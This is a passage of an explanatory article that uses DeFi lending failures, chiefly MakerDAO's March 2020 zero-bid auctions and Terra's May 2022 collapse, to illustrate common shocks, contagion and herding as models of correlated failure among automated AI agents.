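# Contagion through tightly coupled automated protocols as a model of correlated AI failure

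## How automated lending contracts work and how a shock spreads through them

Decentralized finance, or DeFi, is a group of financial services that run on blockchains, the shared public ledgers behind cryptocurrencies. Instead of banks, brokers and exchanges, computer programs hold deposits, make loans, exchange currencies and seize the collateral of borrowers whose loans are no longer safe. These programs run at any hour without a person's approval and freely use one another's services. Several times since 2020, a failure in one program has affected people who had never used it, sometimes within minutes.

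These episodes are relevant to AI because AI agents, which are models set up to take actions as well as give answers, also act automatically and often depend on the same few suppliers. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026), a simulation study of agents that manage people's savings, cites a September 2026 count in which one provider had 80.5% of worldwide chatbot use. When many agents fail together for a related reason, their failures are correlated, and anyone who relied on one agent to catch another's mistake has less protection than they thought. DeFi's public ledger records the loans and forced sales involved in such failures among simpler programs.

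### Contracts, coins and prices

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds assets and executes automatically when someone calls it. A protocol is a set of smart contracts that together offer one service, such as lending or exchange. The largest lending protocol, Aave, held $16.36 billion of assets on 10 November 2026 and had $11.89 billion in outstanding loans, according to EconoTimes' *Aave's Lending Markets Hold $16.36 Billion in TVL* (2026). Its holdings were about half the $34 billion that *DeFi Lending*, a Bank of Canada staff paper (Chiu and Danisman, 2026), reported for July 2025.

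Any contract can use another contract, or the token it issues, without permission, a property called composability. Aave, for example, gives each depositor a token as a receipt, which the depositor can normally sell or use in another protocol. Services built on other contracts inherit their faults. *ASRI* (2026), which proposes a risk index for cryptocurrency markets, points out that failures can spread faster than people can respond when protocols share collateral.

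Much of the borrowing is in pegged coins, tokens meant to hold a fixed value in dollars or another asset. A coin pegged to a currency is called a stablecoin. Some issuers keep reserves and redeem coins at full value for approved customers, while other coins rely on crypto collateral or an algorithm to hold their value. Most people trade on the open market, where the price can drift from the redemption value. A fall below the intended value is called a depeg. Much of this trading goes through automated market makers, contracts that hold two coins and set a price based on the balance between them. *When the Peg Breaks* (Li and Xu, 2026) explains that when holders rush to sell one coin, such a contract keeps buying it until it runs out of the other.

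A lending contract also needs a price for its collateral, which it cannot look up itself, so it gets the price from a component called an oracle. Chainlink's *Decentralized Data Model* describes a widely used design in which several independent operators each report a price and a contract combines the reports once enough have arrived. The operators update the stored price only when the outside price has moved by more than a set amount or a set time has passed. A slow decline in the market therefore reaches the lending contract as a series of steps, and all the loans whose limits lie within one step cross them at the same moment. Some markets instead use a fixed-price oracle, which reports a coin at its intended value regardless of its market price. This protects borrowers from market noise but can leave lenders with the loss if the coin actually fails.

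Lenders deposit assets in a lending protocol for others to borrow, and earn interest at a rate that rises with the share of deposits out on loan. Once borrowers have taken everything in a pool, no lender can withdraw from it until someone repays or deposits more. Each asset has its own pool, but loans link the pools because borrowers pledge one asset to borrow another. In *Contagion in Decentralized Lending Protocols*, Tovanich, Kassoul and colleagues (2023) reconstructed the balance sheets of Compound, an older protocol, and found that most borrowers pledged bitcoin or ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, to borrow stablecoins. Even someone who had lent only stablecoins therefore depended on the price of ether.

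If a borrower's debt exceeds the value of the collateral behind it, the loan becomes bad debt and lenders lose the difference. Which lenders bear the loss depends on how the protocol organizes its markets. Some protocols isolate each market, so only its own lenders lose. Aave's shared pools spread the loss over every depositor in the pool, including those who never dealt with the failed collateral. A supply cap limits the damage one collateral can do by limiting how much of it a market accepts. Many lenders use a vault, a contract that pools deposits and spreads them over lending markets chosen by a manager, which links markets that are otherwise unconnected.

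### One loan

The Aave protocol cannot check a borrower's income or go to court if payments stop, as a bank can, because its borrowers are anonymous blockchain addresses. It instead requires collateral, an asset that the borrower pledges and can lose, worth more than the loan. Some people borrow on these terms to spend dollars without selling their ether, and others to bet on ether with borrowed money.

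Suppose a borrower pledges 100 ether at a price of $2,000, worth $200,000 in all, and borrows $150,000 in a stablecoin. The liquidation threshold is 80%, which means that the loan counts as safe while the debt is no more than 80% of the collateral's value. The price at which it stops being safe follows directly:

liquidation price = debt ÷ (threshold × units of collateral) = 150,000 ÷ (0.80 × 100) = $1,875

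That is a fall of 6.25%. *Health Factor*, a page in Aave's documentation, expresses the same condition as a ratio: collateral value times threshold, divided by debt. Here the ratio starts at 1.07 and reaches 1 at $1,875.

Below that price, anyone may carry out a liquidation, the forced sale or seizure of collateral once a debt passes a set share of the collateral's value. On Aave, a liquidator can at first repay up to half the debt on a loan this size and receives collateral of equal value plus a bonus. With a 5% bonus, the liquidator repays $75,000 and receives 42 ether, worth $78,750 at $1,875 each. The borrower loses $3,750 to the bonus and keeps 58 ether against a debt of $75,000. The loan can't be liquidated again until the price falls to about $1,616. If no one liquidates the loan before the ratio drops to 0.95, at about $1,781, a liquidator can repay the whole debt at once. Bots carry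 out most liquidations because the bonus goes to whoever acts first.

Whether lenders are repaid in full depends on how quickly liquidators act. The price can fall 16% from $1,875, to $1,575, before the collateral no longer covers the debt plus the 5% bonus. Below $1,500, the loan is bad debt. This margin is usually enough, but liquidators have to sell the collateral they seize, and with a 5% bonus they lose money if their sale pushes the price down by more than 4.8%. They also fail to act in time when the price drops through the whole range in one jump or when the blockchain is congested.

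This loan is somewhat riskier than usual. Chiu and Danisman found that between January 2023 and May 2025 the median ratio was 1.84 among ordinary Aave borrowers and 1.44 among those who borrowed, bought more collateral with the proceeds and borrowed again. The second group made up only 2% of active users but took about 20% of the money lent, so borrowers with thinner margins than most held a good part of the debt. Actual thresholds are a little looser than 80%. A January 2026 proposal to Aave's voters, *Addition of Isolated Bluechip Collateral E-Modes on Aave v3*, gives the standard figure for ether as 83–84%. A higher threshold gives each loan more room, but it also lets borrowers take on more debt against the same ether.

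Automated lending has a decent record in ordinary years. Chiu and Danisman put Aave's bad debt in 2024 at zero, compared with bad loans of 0.59% at five large American banks. Aave avoided losses by selling borrowers' collateral early, but those sales can also spread a shock to the wider market.

### How a fall feeds on itself

The liquidator who took 42 ether will normally sell it to get back the stablecoins, and the sale lowers the price for everyone else. *Mitigating Decentralized Finance Liquidations with Reversible Call Options* (2023) documents a case in which a liquidator seized ether from a single Compound loan and immediately sold part of it on the exchange Uniswap, where the price of ether dropped by 6.95%. A drop of that size across the whole market would have been enough to liquidate the loan above. But this one happened on a single exchange, so an oracle that draws on many sources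 would have registered a smaller drop.

When liquidations lower the price and so trigger further liquidations, the result is a liquidation cascade. Its arithmetic is simple. Let *d* be the initial fall, and suppose that each 1% fall forces sales that lower the price by a further fraction *g* of 1%. The first round of forced sales adds *g* × *d*, the second adds *g*² × *d*, and so on. For any *g* below 1 the rounds shrink and the sum is finite:

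total fall = *d* + *gd* + *g*²*d* + … = *d* ÷ (1 − *g*)

With *d* = 5% and *g* = 0.5, the rounds are 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% and so on, and they add up to 10%. (Adding percentages like this is an approximation, which gets rougher as the falls get larger.)

| *g* | Total fall after an initial 5% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 0.2 | 6.25% |
| 0.5 | 10% |
| 0.8 | 25% |
| 0.9 | 50% |
| 1 or more | no limit of its own |

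The loan in the worked example survives a 5% fall if nobody else has to sell. At *g* = 0.2, forced sales deepen the same fall to 6.25%, exactly the point at which the loan fails, and the borrower loses collateral because of other people's debts. At *g* = 1, each round is as large as the last, so the fall continues until something outside the formula stops it. The vulnerable loans may run out, new buyers may arrive, or a circuit breaker may trigger. A circuit breaker here means any rule or power that stops, slows or limits an automated process under stress.

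*g* is the dollars of forced sales that a 1% fall sets off, multiplied by the percentage by which each dollar of sales lowers the price. If a 1% fall forces $10 million of sales, and it takes $20 million of sales to move the price by 1%, then *g* is 0.5. Both quantities change in a crash. A 1% fall can force more sales when several large loans have similar liquidation prices. On 5 December 2026, three Aave loans backed by almost 210,000 ether had liquidation prices between $1,388 and $1,396, according to EconoTimes' *Three Positions on Aave Liquidated, Involving 31,636 Ether (ETH)* (2026). Each dollar of sales also lowers the price more when buyers withdraw. Garcia Seuma (2026), in *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade*, examined seven crashes on crypto futures exchanges between 2022 and 2025 and found that a given amount of selling moved the price further than usual in every one.

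Garcia Seuma also measured *g* directly for the October 2025 crash on Hyperliquid, an exchange that publishes every trade, and found it was roughly 0.1 to 0.2. Forced sales on the open market came to $644 million in the first half hour and $733 million over the whole episode, so the later rounds added only about 14%. The process was far from runaway, even though the crash was the largest liquidation event the crypto futures market had seen. But the figure covers one exchange, whose own backstop fund absorbed 63% of the forced selling before it could reach the open market. Exchanges also share a price, so selling on one can set off liquidations on another, and *g* for the market as a whole may have been higher.

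The formula did badly as a forecast. Crashes that began with a high *g* should have grown more, in proportion to 1 ÷ (1 − *g*), but Garcia Seuma found no such relation in tests that would almost certainly have detected it. One reason is that the two halves of *g* tended to offset each other, since each dollar of selling usually moved the price less when more loans were at risk. The formula is therefore best used to describe how a shock grows and to warn of what happens when *g* is near 1.

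Lending protocols have mostly stayed well clear of that point. Tovanich and colleagues stress-tested Compound and found that a chain of failures was possible, but only after a fairly large fall in the price of bitcoin or ether. Chiu and Danisman found that ten waves of liquidations accounted for about 80% of all value liquidated on Aave, with limited effects on the wider market. The largest wave, in August 2024, totaled $258 million. Long quiet periods broken by short bursts are a poor guide to the worst case, though, since a protocol can look safe for years only because the price never moved fast enough to test it.

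### Tight coupling

The sociologist Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984) is the best-known account of why some systems turn small faults into disasters. He placed systems on two scales. The first, interactive complexity, is how far parts can affect one another outside the planned sequence, in ways that neither designers nor operators foresaw. The second is coupling. In a tightly coupled system, the steps come in a fixed order with no slack between the parts, and nobody can pause to find another way, so one part's failure reaches the next before anyone can step in. *Accidents, Normal*, his encyclopedia entry on the theory, gives a dam as an example of tight coupling without much complexity, because when a part fails, everyone understands why but nobody can isolate it. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a missing teacher has a substitute and a bad decision can wait. Systems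 high on both scales will sooner or later have an accident that no safeguard was built for. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they come with the design, however rare they are. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators could easily have handled any one of four failures, but not all four interacting. He concluded that trying harder is not enough, and that the most dangerous systems need simpler connections and more slack, or should not exist.

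Lending contracts closely fit the description of tight coupling. Liquidation follows one fixed sequence, no official can give a borrower more time, and the only buffer is the extra collateral that the designers deliberately included. A plain liquidation cascade is not very complex, though. It should surprise nobody, because it follows from rules that anyone can read. Garcia Seuma's earlier paper, *Where does the criticality live?* (2026), makes this point about futures exchanges, where the rulebook sets out the whole loop. In Perrow's terms, such a cascade is closer to the dam than to the reactor. Composability moves DeFi towards the reactor, because once one protocol's token serves as another's collateral, faults can combine in ways that no single team designed. *A formal framework for the economic security of DeFi compositions* (2026) adds that attackers look for combinations they can profit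 from.

### Three ways of failing together

When many automated parties fail at once, the timing alone is weak evidence of the cause, and the remedy depends on the cause. *Mapping Microscopic and Systemic Risks in TradFi and DeFi* (Aufiero, Bartolucci and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on financial crises, uses an older distinction between narrow events, which begin at one institution and spread, and broad events, which strike many institutions together. Automated systems need a third category, because they can also fail together by all following the same rule.

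A common shock is one event that hits many parties at once because they depend on the same thing. If a hundred lending markets read the price of ether from one oracle and the oracle reports half the true price, all hundred liquidate healthy borrowers, even if no money passes between them. Similarly, if an attacker tampers with an AI model that thousands of companies use, every agent built on it goes wrong on the same day. Using several independent oracles, or several models, would help, but cutting the connections between the agents would not.

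Contagion is the spread of a failure from one party to another through a link between them. Suppose a vault has lent to two markets and one of them fails. The vault's depositors rush to withdraw, and the vault pays them out of the sound market, which soon runs out of cash. Borrowers in that market then pay much higher interest, although their own collateral is fine. Similarly, an AI agent reading supplier invoices might misplace a decimal point and pass the total to a second agent that orders stock. The second agent then spends ten times the budget without having made a mistake of its own. A limit or a check on the link between the agents stops the damage, and it matters little whether they run on the same model.

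In herding, many parties take the same action at once because they follow the same strategy or signal. This can occur without any malfunction. Thousands of borrowers might use a tool that sells some ether and repays part of the loan whenever the health ratio drops below 1.1. The rule is prudent for each borrower, but a sharp fall in ether's price sets off all the tools in the same minute, and their combined selling deepens the fall. Similarly, Kohli's AI savings managers cut their clients' shareholdings when markets become volatile, and they sell together because they measure volatility in the same way.

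A population that relies on the same model, software or method is a monoculture. Monoculture makes both common shocks and herding more likely, so the two are easy to confuse, but a measure that reduces one may not reduce the other. In Kohli's simulation, a single compromised provider did about 5.7 times as much damage when users were concentrated on a few providers as in a diversified market. Yet spreading clients over more providers changed severe market-wide selling by only 0.2%. Varying the agents' risk rules, spreading their trades over several days and capping their share of trading cut it by 63%. These results depend on the model's assumptions about how agents trade, but they show why counting AI providers is not enough to measure the danger.

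Real episodes often combine a common shock, contagion and herding. In a liquidation cascade, a fall in the price of ether is a common shock to everyone who pledged it as collateral. The forced sales then push the price down further and hurt other borrowers, which is contagion. If many borrowers have automated their selling in the same way, herding adds to the damage. The cases from 2020 to 2026 can be sorted by which of the three caused the most harm.

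## MakerDAO, March 2020: collateral auctions won with bids of zero

On 12 and 13 March 2020, a few bots took about $8.3 million of borrowers' ether from MakerDAO, a lending protocol on Ethereum, and paid almost nothing for it. Borrowers on MakerDAO pledge ether or another asset and receive newly created DAI, a dollar stablecoin. The protocol has no separate lenders. DAI holders rely on the collateral behind the coin, and if it falls short, the protocol creates and sells more of a second token, MKR. This dilutes existing MKR holders, so they bear losses caused by the rules they vote on.

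### How an auction should go

Aave pays liquidators a set bonus, but MakerDAO auctioned the collateral, so the price depended on competition among bidders. These bidders, called keepers, mostly used bots. MakerDAO could auction a loan's collateral once the ether was worth less than 150% of the debt, and it added a 13% penalty to what the borrower owed.

*An Empirical Study of DeFi Liquidations* (Qin, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) describes an auction with two phases. Suppose a lot of 50 ether, the largest size at the time, is worth $7,500 and secures a debt of 5,000 DAI. With the penalty, the auction has to raise 5,650 DAI. In the first phase, bidders offer increasing amounts of DAI for the whole lot. Once someone offers 5,650, bidders compete to accept less ether for that sum. If the winner accepts 39 ether, worth $5,850, the borrower gets the other 11 ether back.

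The auctions had no minimum price, and each closed if ten minutes passed without a higher bid. A bidder who offered zero and was not outbid in that time took all 50 ether. The borrower then got nothing back, and 5,000 DAI stayed in circulation with no collateral behind them. A participant explained in MakerDAO's *Episode 77* (2020), the summary of a public call held during the crash, that the "zero" bids were actually for the smallest possible unit of DAI, 10⁻¹⁸ of a coin.

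### The crash

The price of ether collapsed on 12 March amid panic over the coronavirus pandemic. *What Really Happened To MakerDAO?*, a reconstruction by the blockchain data firm Glassnode, puts the fall at 43% in a day, from $194 to $111. *The Market Collapse of March 12-13, 2020* (2020), a retrospective by MakerDAO's own team, puts it at more than 50% over 36 hours.

People rushing to trade and rescue their loans overloaded Ethereum. Users bid for space in each block by offering fees, and the miners who assembled blocks at the time had an incentive to take the highest bids first. Users quote these fees in gwei, billionths of an ether, per unit of computation. Glassnode found that the average fee rose more than sixfold on 12 March, to almost 80 gwei. The hourly average reached about 200 gwei that day and passed 400 the next.

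The congestion also delayed updates from MakerDAO's oracle, which already held back each new price for an hour by design. At one point the oracle reported $166 when ether was trading at about $130. When an update got through, the reported price dropped by more than 20% at once. Some borrowers relied on automatic repayment tools, but that single drop took the reported price past both their chosen minimum and the liquidation limit.

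Around 1,200 loans went to auction. Because the protocol divided large loans into lots of 50 ether, MakerDAO counted 4,447 auctions. The largest loan to fail lost around 35,000 ether, enough for 700 lots. *Quantitative analysis of makerDAOs liquidation system* (Kjaeer, 2021), a thesis based on blockchain records, reports 4,094 ether auctions on the two days. Only 29.6% of them raised the debt and penalty in full, compared with 96.8% before the crash. *Evidence of Mempool Manipulation on Black Thursday*, by Blocknative, a company that monitors transactions waiting to enter the blockchain, reports 1,462 sales at zero out of 3,994 auctions, or 36.6%. Zero bids therefore account for only about half of the auctions that fell short, and in the rest the winner paid something, but less than the borrower owed.

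On the call that day, the protocol's developers and voters described one keeper bidding close to zero DAI and paying fees of 300 gwei, with no one bidding against it. They could not change the auction rules in time, because a security delay kept any vote from taking effect for 24 hours. The free sales ended after ether's price steadied and other keepers found enough DAI to outbid the low bidders.

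### Who paid

Borrowers lost the $8.3 million of ether but kept the DAI they had borrowed, so their net loss was much smaller. Larsen (2020), in *Memo re: impact of market panics on DeFi*, written at an investment firm three days after the crash, estimated that they lost $1–2 million beyond the usual penalty. The Block's *MakerDAO won't compensate Vaults affected by liquidations during the March market crash* puts the figure at up to $2.5 million. ("Vault" was MakerDAO's name for a single borrower's loan, unlike the pooled vaults described earlier.)

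The gap in DAI's backing was larger. Early estimates ranged from $4 million, in The Defiant's *Ether Plunge Tests DeFi Giant While Ripple Effects Have Just Begun* (2020), to Larsen's $5.6 million. In its retrospective, MakerDAO put the gap at about 5.4 million DAI. Subtracting that amount and a 13% penalty on it from $8.3 million leaves about $2.2 million, which roughly fits the estimates of what borrowers lost.

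MKR holders covered the shortfall but voted against compensating the borrowers. The insurer Nexus Mutual also rejected borrowers' claims, because the cause was neither a bug nor a hack. People who only held DAI lost nothing, and for a while they could sell it for more than a dollar.

Qin and colleagues calculated that liquidators on MakerDAO made $13.13 million in March 2020, about a fifth of the profits they found across four protocols in two years. The figure covers the whole month and includes lots that sold cheaply but not for zero. It is probably too high, because they valued the ether at the oracle's price, which lagged behind the falling market price.

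### What the bots had in common

MakerDAO gave away bidding software called auction-keeper, which it described on the program's page as a reference implementation that operators could run unchanged or borrow from. MakerDAO's *Auction Keeper Bot Setup Guide* treats the transaction fee as an optional setting, and a sample log from October 2019 shows the bot sending transactions at the default fee. Kjaeer found that the program had no proper strategy for setting fees. Its developers merged a fix on 13 March, the day after the crash.

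If most keepers ran this program, the episode would be an early case of monoculture among automated agents. If four bots each fail in one crisis out of ten, all four fail together in one crisis out of 10,000 when their failures are independent, but in one out of ten when the same fault causes every failure.

The evidence does not establish that this happened, though. MakerDAO counted about four keepers active in the crash, some with several bots, and they did not all fail in the same way. The Maker Foundation, which was developing the protocol, ran a bot that could not bid for several hours because of technical problems during the congestion. Another keeper ran out of DAI. The remaining two got their transactions through and used the lack of competition to bid zero. MakerDAO did not report which software each of them ran. CoinDesk, by contrast, reported that many keepers shut down because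 they could not sell ether for DAI fast enough or feared its price would fall before they could. Some had bought ether at 170 DAI and sold it two hours later at 130.

Low fees were only part of the technical problem. Ethereum numbers each account's transactions and processes them in order, so one missing transaction blocks all the later ones, whatever fee they offer. Blocknative traced an example in auction 1866. A bot bid zero at 15:59:50 with a fee of 200 gwei. Eight minutes later, while the auction was still open, an honest bot submitted a bid with a fee of 450 gwei. That bid was blocked because the network had dropped an earlier transaction from the same account. The honest bot tried again at 4,500 gwei, more than twenty times its rival's fee, but it was still blocked and the auction had closed. Kjaeer notes that many bots did not check whether their transactions had gone through.

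Every keeper also needed DAI to bid, and DAI was scarce. Borrowers were buying it to repay their loans, and at one point it traded at $1.126. Each bid locked up a keeper's DAI until someone outbid it or the auction ended. Keepers then took perhaps six to eight hours to turn the ether they won back into DAI, according to MakerDAO's *Episode 79* (2020), a summary of a call on 18 March. Better software could have fixed the fees and the stuck transactions, but four entirely different programs would still have run short of DAI. The honest bidders' failure is therefore best described as a common shock to a very small group, though similar software may have made the failure worse. The group stayed small afterwards. Qin and colleagues found an average of only 1.99 bidders per MakerDAO auction in data up to April 2021.

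Blocknative argued that someone had engineered the event. It found more than 20 accounts flooding the network with low-fee transactions from 09:00 UTC on 12 March, including one that sent 418 versions of the same transaction in under an hour. The flood would have worsened congestion, but much of it came hours before the zero bids, and Blocknative conceded that it might be related to a known trading tactic. MakerDAO found too little evidence to confirm or rule out an attack.

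The auction design mattered at least as much as the bots. Compound went through the same crash on the same congested network and stayed solvent. Its liquidators received collateral at a fixed discount, so a lack of rivals could not push the price to zero. They could also repay debts in several coins. Larsen pointed out that Compound also had an easier test, with about $20 million of loans compared with more than $100 million on MakerDAO.

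### The oracle delay and the unused shutdown

The oracle's built-in delay acts as a circuit breaker by giving borrowers an hour's warning of the price the protocol will use to assess their loans. Together with the congestion, it gave some of them time to add collateral or repay, if they were willing to pay very high fees. MakerDAO says the slow prices also gave keepers more time to find DAI. But a delay reduces the number of unsafe loans only if people use the time, and on 12 March many couldn't get a transaction through. The loans they failed to rescue then went to auction in quick succession. The delay also did harm when the price of ether rose again, since Glassnode found that the protocol liquidated some loans after the price had recovered.

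MKR holders had a stronger tool, emergency shutdown, which closes the whole protocol and lets people claim the collateral at a fixed price. On the 12 March call, one participant called a shutdown catastrophic, and nobody could name a threshold for using it. A member of the risk team preferred to sell MKR, which would leave DAI fully backed, and the voters chose to do that.

Shutdown would have protected borrowers still awaiting liquidation, because they could have withdrawn any collateral beyond the value of their debt. It would have moved the loss from MKR holders to DAI holders. A gap of 5.4 million spread over more than 100 million DAI is at most about five cents a coin, and an early shutdown would have left a smaller gap. Shutdown would probably have done more harm to other protocols, which used DAI as their dollar and would have had to replace it during the crash.

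### Repairs

The sale of new MKR began on 19 March. The Block (2020) reported that three addresses won all of the first completed auctions, paying 1.65 million DAI for 6,226 MKR, and passed the tokens to an address belonging to the Maker Foundation's trading desk. The Foundation said its help gave bidders no capital or other advantage. By 29 March the protocol had sold 20,980 MKR for 5.3 million DAI, an average of about 253 DAI each, which filled nearly all of the gap.

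MKR holders also lengthened the time each bid stayed open from ten minutes to six hours and raised the maximum lot from 50 to 500 ether, so that keepers needed fewer transactions and had longer to send them. From 17 March to mid-November, all 356 ether auctions in Kjaeer's data raised the full debt and penalty, although there was no comparable wave of liquidations in that period. But the longer auctions locked up keepers' DAI for hours, which made a shortage more likely. Later in 2020, the developers added a cap on the total debt under auction at one time.

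The bot improved as well. The documentation for a later version, Sky's *auction-keeper*, describes a program that raises the fee on a waiting transaction by 12.5% every few blocks, up to a maximum, and clears stuck transactions when it starts. (Sky is MakerDAO's successor.)

Within a week of the crash, MakerDAO added a circuit breaker that allowed a vote to freeze liquidations without the 24-hour delay. It could stop new auctions but not those already under way, and a freeze risked leaving the protocol with collateral that kept losing value. The developers then replaced the auctions with a new design, which ChainSecurity, a security firm, audited in early 2021. The price now starts high and falls until a bidder accepts it, so a bidder can get ether for free only if no one buys at a higher price first. The design still depends on bidders taking part, so it keeps a circuit breaker. ChainSecurity's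 *DSS Emergency Spells*, a 2025 audit, covers ready-made emergency actions that can trigger the breaker or stop the oracle.

To ease the shortage of DAI, MKR holders voted on 16 March to accept as collateral USDC, a stablecoin run by a consortium of Circle and Coinbase. A keeper could now pledge $125 of USDC and receive 100 DAI without having to find a seller. At first the protocol charged a 20% fee and limited this borrowing to 20 million DAI. Some members objected that the consortium could freeze the collateral. DAI later came to depend on USDC so heavily that when USDC lost its peg in March 2023, DAI did too.

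## Terra, May 2022: the collapse of an algorithmic stablecoin

MakerDAO filled a gap of about 5.4 million DAI in 2020 by creating and selling new MKR tokens. The Terra blockchain used much the same method to support an entire dollar stablecoin, UST, whose supply reached 18.5 billion with little collateral behind it. Holders relied instead on a rule that let them exchange UST for newly created LUNA, Terra's own token. *Anatomy of a Run* (Liu, Makarov and Schoar, 2023), a study of the blockchain's records, estimates that the collapse of both coins wiped out $50 billion of market value in three days.

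### The mint-and-burn rule

A swap contract on Terra let anyone exchange 1 UST for $1 worth of LUNA, or the reverse. It destroyed the coins it received and created the coins it paid out. If UST traded at $0.98, a trader could buy one, swap it for $1 worth of LUNA and sell the LUNA for a profit of two cents. The trade also removed UST from circulation, which tended to push its price back up.

The contract read LUNA's price from an oracle every 30 seconds and created as many LUNA as it took to make up a dollar. Let *R* be the dollars of UST that people redeem and *V* the market value of all LUNA. Then:

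growth in the supply of LUNA = *R* ÷ *V*

Suppose there are 1,000 UST and 100 LUNA. While LUNA trades at $20, *V* is $2,000, and redeeming 100 UST creates 5 LUNA, which increases the LUNA supply by 5%. Now suppose LUNA falls to $5, and UST holders start redeeming 100 UST at a time. They sell the LUNA they receive, other LUNA holders sell too, and *V* halves after each round.

| Round | Value of all LUNA | Price of one LUNA | LUNA created for 100 UST | Supply afterwards |
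|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500 | $5.00 | 20 | 120 |
| 2 | $250 | $2.08 | 48 | 168 |
| 3 | $125 | $0.74 | 134 | 302 |
| 4 | $62.50 | $0.21 | 484 | 786 |
| 5 | $31.25 | $0.04 | 2,516 | 3,302 |

After five rounds, half the UST is still outstanding. Redeeming the rest on the same terms would raise the LUNA supply to about 48 billion. Terra's contract kept creating more tokens to sell, whereas a liquidation cascade ends once liquidators have sold the vulnerable borrowers' collateral.

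The result depends on the assumed halving. If *V* had stayed at $500, ten rounds would have left 619 LUNA worth $0.81 each. Liu and colleagues point out that fully rational investors would have treated UST as a claim on LUNA from the start, so redemptions need not have lowered LUNA's price. But social media discussions suggested that many people valued LUNA with little regard to how much UST existed. When the total value of LUNA fell to that of UST, they took it as a signal to sell. Badev and Watsky (2023) give an extreme case in *Interconnected DeFi*, a Federal Reserve staff paper. If all LUNA is worth $0.50 in total, the contract cannot pay $1 for even one UST.

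To deter price manipulation, the contract charged a fee that rose when swaps exceeded a daily limit, which Terra's voters had set at $293 million in February 2022. During the run, the fee rose along with UST's discount and removed much of the profit from swapping. That slowed the creation of LUNA, but it also weakened the buying of UST that the design relied on to restore the peg.

### Why so many people held UST

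Most UST was deposited in Anchor, a lending protocol on Terra that paid depositors about 19.5% a year. Aave and Compound were paying 2–3% on other stablecoins in early 2022. Anchor's income from borrowers did not cover the interest, so Terraform Labs, which developed Terra, and a foundation it had set up paid the difference, which reached $6 million a day by April 2022. Between 20% and 60% of Anchor's loans went to people who deposited the borrowed UST straight back into Anchor.

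UST had already lost its peg twice. In May 2021 it took about a week to recover, and in January 2022 it lost the peg more briefly. The US Securities and Exchange Commission later alleged that the trading firm Jump had secretly bought more than 62 million UST to support the price in 2021. Many depositors appear to have taken that recovery as proof that the mechanism worked. The supply was also only 2–2.5 billion UST at the time, small enough for Terraform Labs to rescue.

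### The run, day by day

By 7 May 2022, the total market value of LUNA was only about $4 billion more than that of UST. That day, two large accounts withdrew 375–400 million UST from Anchor. One started at about 05:00 UTC and sent its coins to the exchange Binance in batches. The other moved 175 million to Ethereum around noon but did not sell.

At 21:44, Terraform Labs took 150 million UST out of a trading pool on Curve, an exchange for stablecoins, as part of a planned move to a new pool. A few minutes later, the first account sold 85 million UST on Curve in a single trade. Other large holders sold next, and the second account sold 150 million after them. UST fell to 2.5% below a dollar before the company's bots brought the discount back to 0.5%.

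Terraform Labs and its foundation spent about $2.5 billion, mostly in bitcoin, to defend the two coins. UST stayed near $1 until the evening of 9 May, when the total market value of LUNA fell to that of UST. Withdrawals from Anchor then sped up and UST fell to $0.75, according to Liu and colleagues. Nansen, a blockchain data firm, puts the day's low at $0.35. The defense also spread the damage, because the foundation's sales lowered the price of bitcoin, as Badev and Watsky note.

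UST then traded between $0.20 and $0.90 for several days and was below $0.20 by the end of 13 May. Anchor held less than 2 billion UST, down from about 12 billion before the run. Most depositors had sold their UST on exchanges, where it was cheap enough for other traders to buy it and swap it for LUNA. Two unidentified smart contracts swapped the most, about 1.1 billion of the 7.4 billion UST. People started the run, but automated traders did much of the swapping, which increased LUNA's supply from less than 1 billion to 5.89 trillion. LUNA's price fell to about $0.000001.

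Large depositors left first and lost the smallest share of their money. Liu and colleagues sorted about 160,000 addresses by how much they had in Anchor before the run:

| Deposit in UST | Addresses | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 | 43,885 | 76% |
| 1,000–10,000 | 63,360 | 60% |
| 10,000–100,000 | 40,688 | 46% |
| 100,000–1 million | 10,397 | 37% |
| 1–10 million | 1,230 | 32% |
| Over 10 million | 109 | 27% |

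The largest depositors had withdrawn almost everything by the end of 12 May. The smallest kept adding money, on average, until 10 May, and some bought UST in the hope of a recovery. Except among the largest depositors, holders of older accounts lost more than newcomers with similar balances, perhaps because they had seen UST recover in 2021.

The depositors could all read the same public ledger, which gave the quickest of them a signal to leave together, so the run was a case of herding. Contagion followed when the swap contract passed the loss on to LUNA holders, including those who had never used Anchor. Their tokens had been worth about $22 billion on 7 May. Liu and colleagues and Nansen both concluded that a single attacker was unlikely to have caused the collapse, although some observers suspected an attack by a trader who had bet against bitcoin.

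### Halting the blockchain

On 12 May, Terra's validators, the operators who processed its transactions, stopped the blockchain because they were worried about who would control it. Validators' power depended on how much LUNA they and their supporters had staked, or committed as a guarantee of honest work, and LUNA now cost about two cents. A few million dollars' worth could have bought control of the network, according to Blockworks' *Terra Community Halts and Patches Chain To Protect What's Left*. Anchor still held 2.4 billion UST, and there was about $279 million in other staked assets, mostly ether.

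The validators restarted Terra about two hours later with a patch that blocked new staking. This made a takeover harder but left the swap contract running. yyctrader reported in *Terra Temporarily Halts Blockchain To Prevent Governance Attack* that the supply of LUNA was nearly 34 billion around the time of the halt. The supply grew another 170-fold before swaps ended on 13 May.

The validators stopped the blockchain again about eight hours after the restart, according to times given by Forkast. When Terra next came back, it had no working swap contract, and its channels to many other blockchains were closed. Switching off swaps on 9 May would have spared LUNA holders most of the dilution, but UST holders would have lost their only guaranteed way to redeem. Halting the whole blockchain not only stopped swaps but also kept people from withdrawing deposits or repaying loans.

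### The price feed that stopped at its minimum

Another circuit breaker caused direct harm on 12 May. Venus, a lending protocol on a blockchain linked to Binance, accepted LUNA as collateral and took its price from a Chainlink feed. The feed had a preset minimum of $0.10, meant to guard against flash crashes and manipulation. CodeHawks' *The Standard* (2023), a submission to a code-review contest, quotes the line of the contract that rejects any new price outside the allowed range, leaving the last accepted price in place.

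In its incident report, Venus Protocol says the feed stopped at $0.107 at about 09:20 UTC. LUNA kept falling on the exchanges, but Venus still accepted it at the old price. Its staff noticed four hours later, when LUNA was trading at about $0.01, and paused the protocol at about 15:15.

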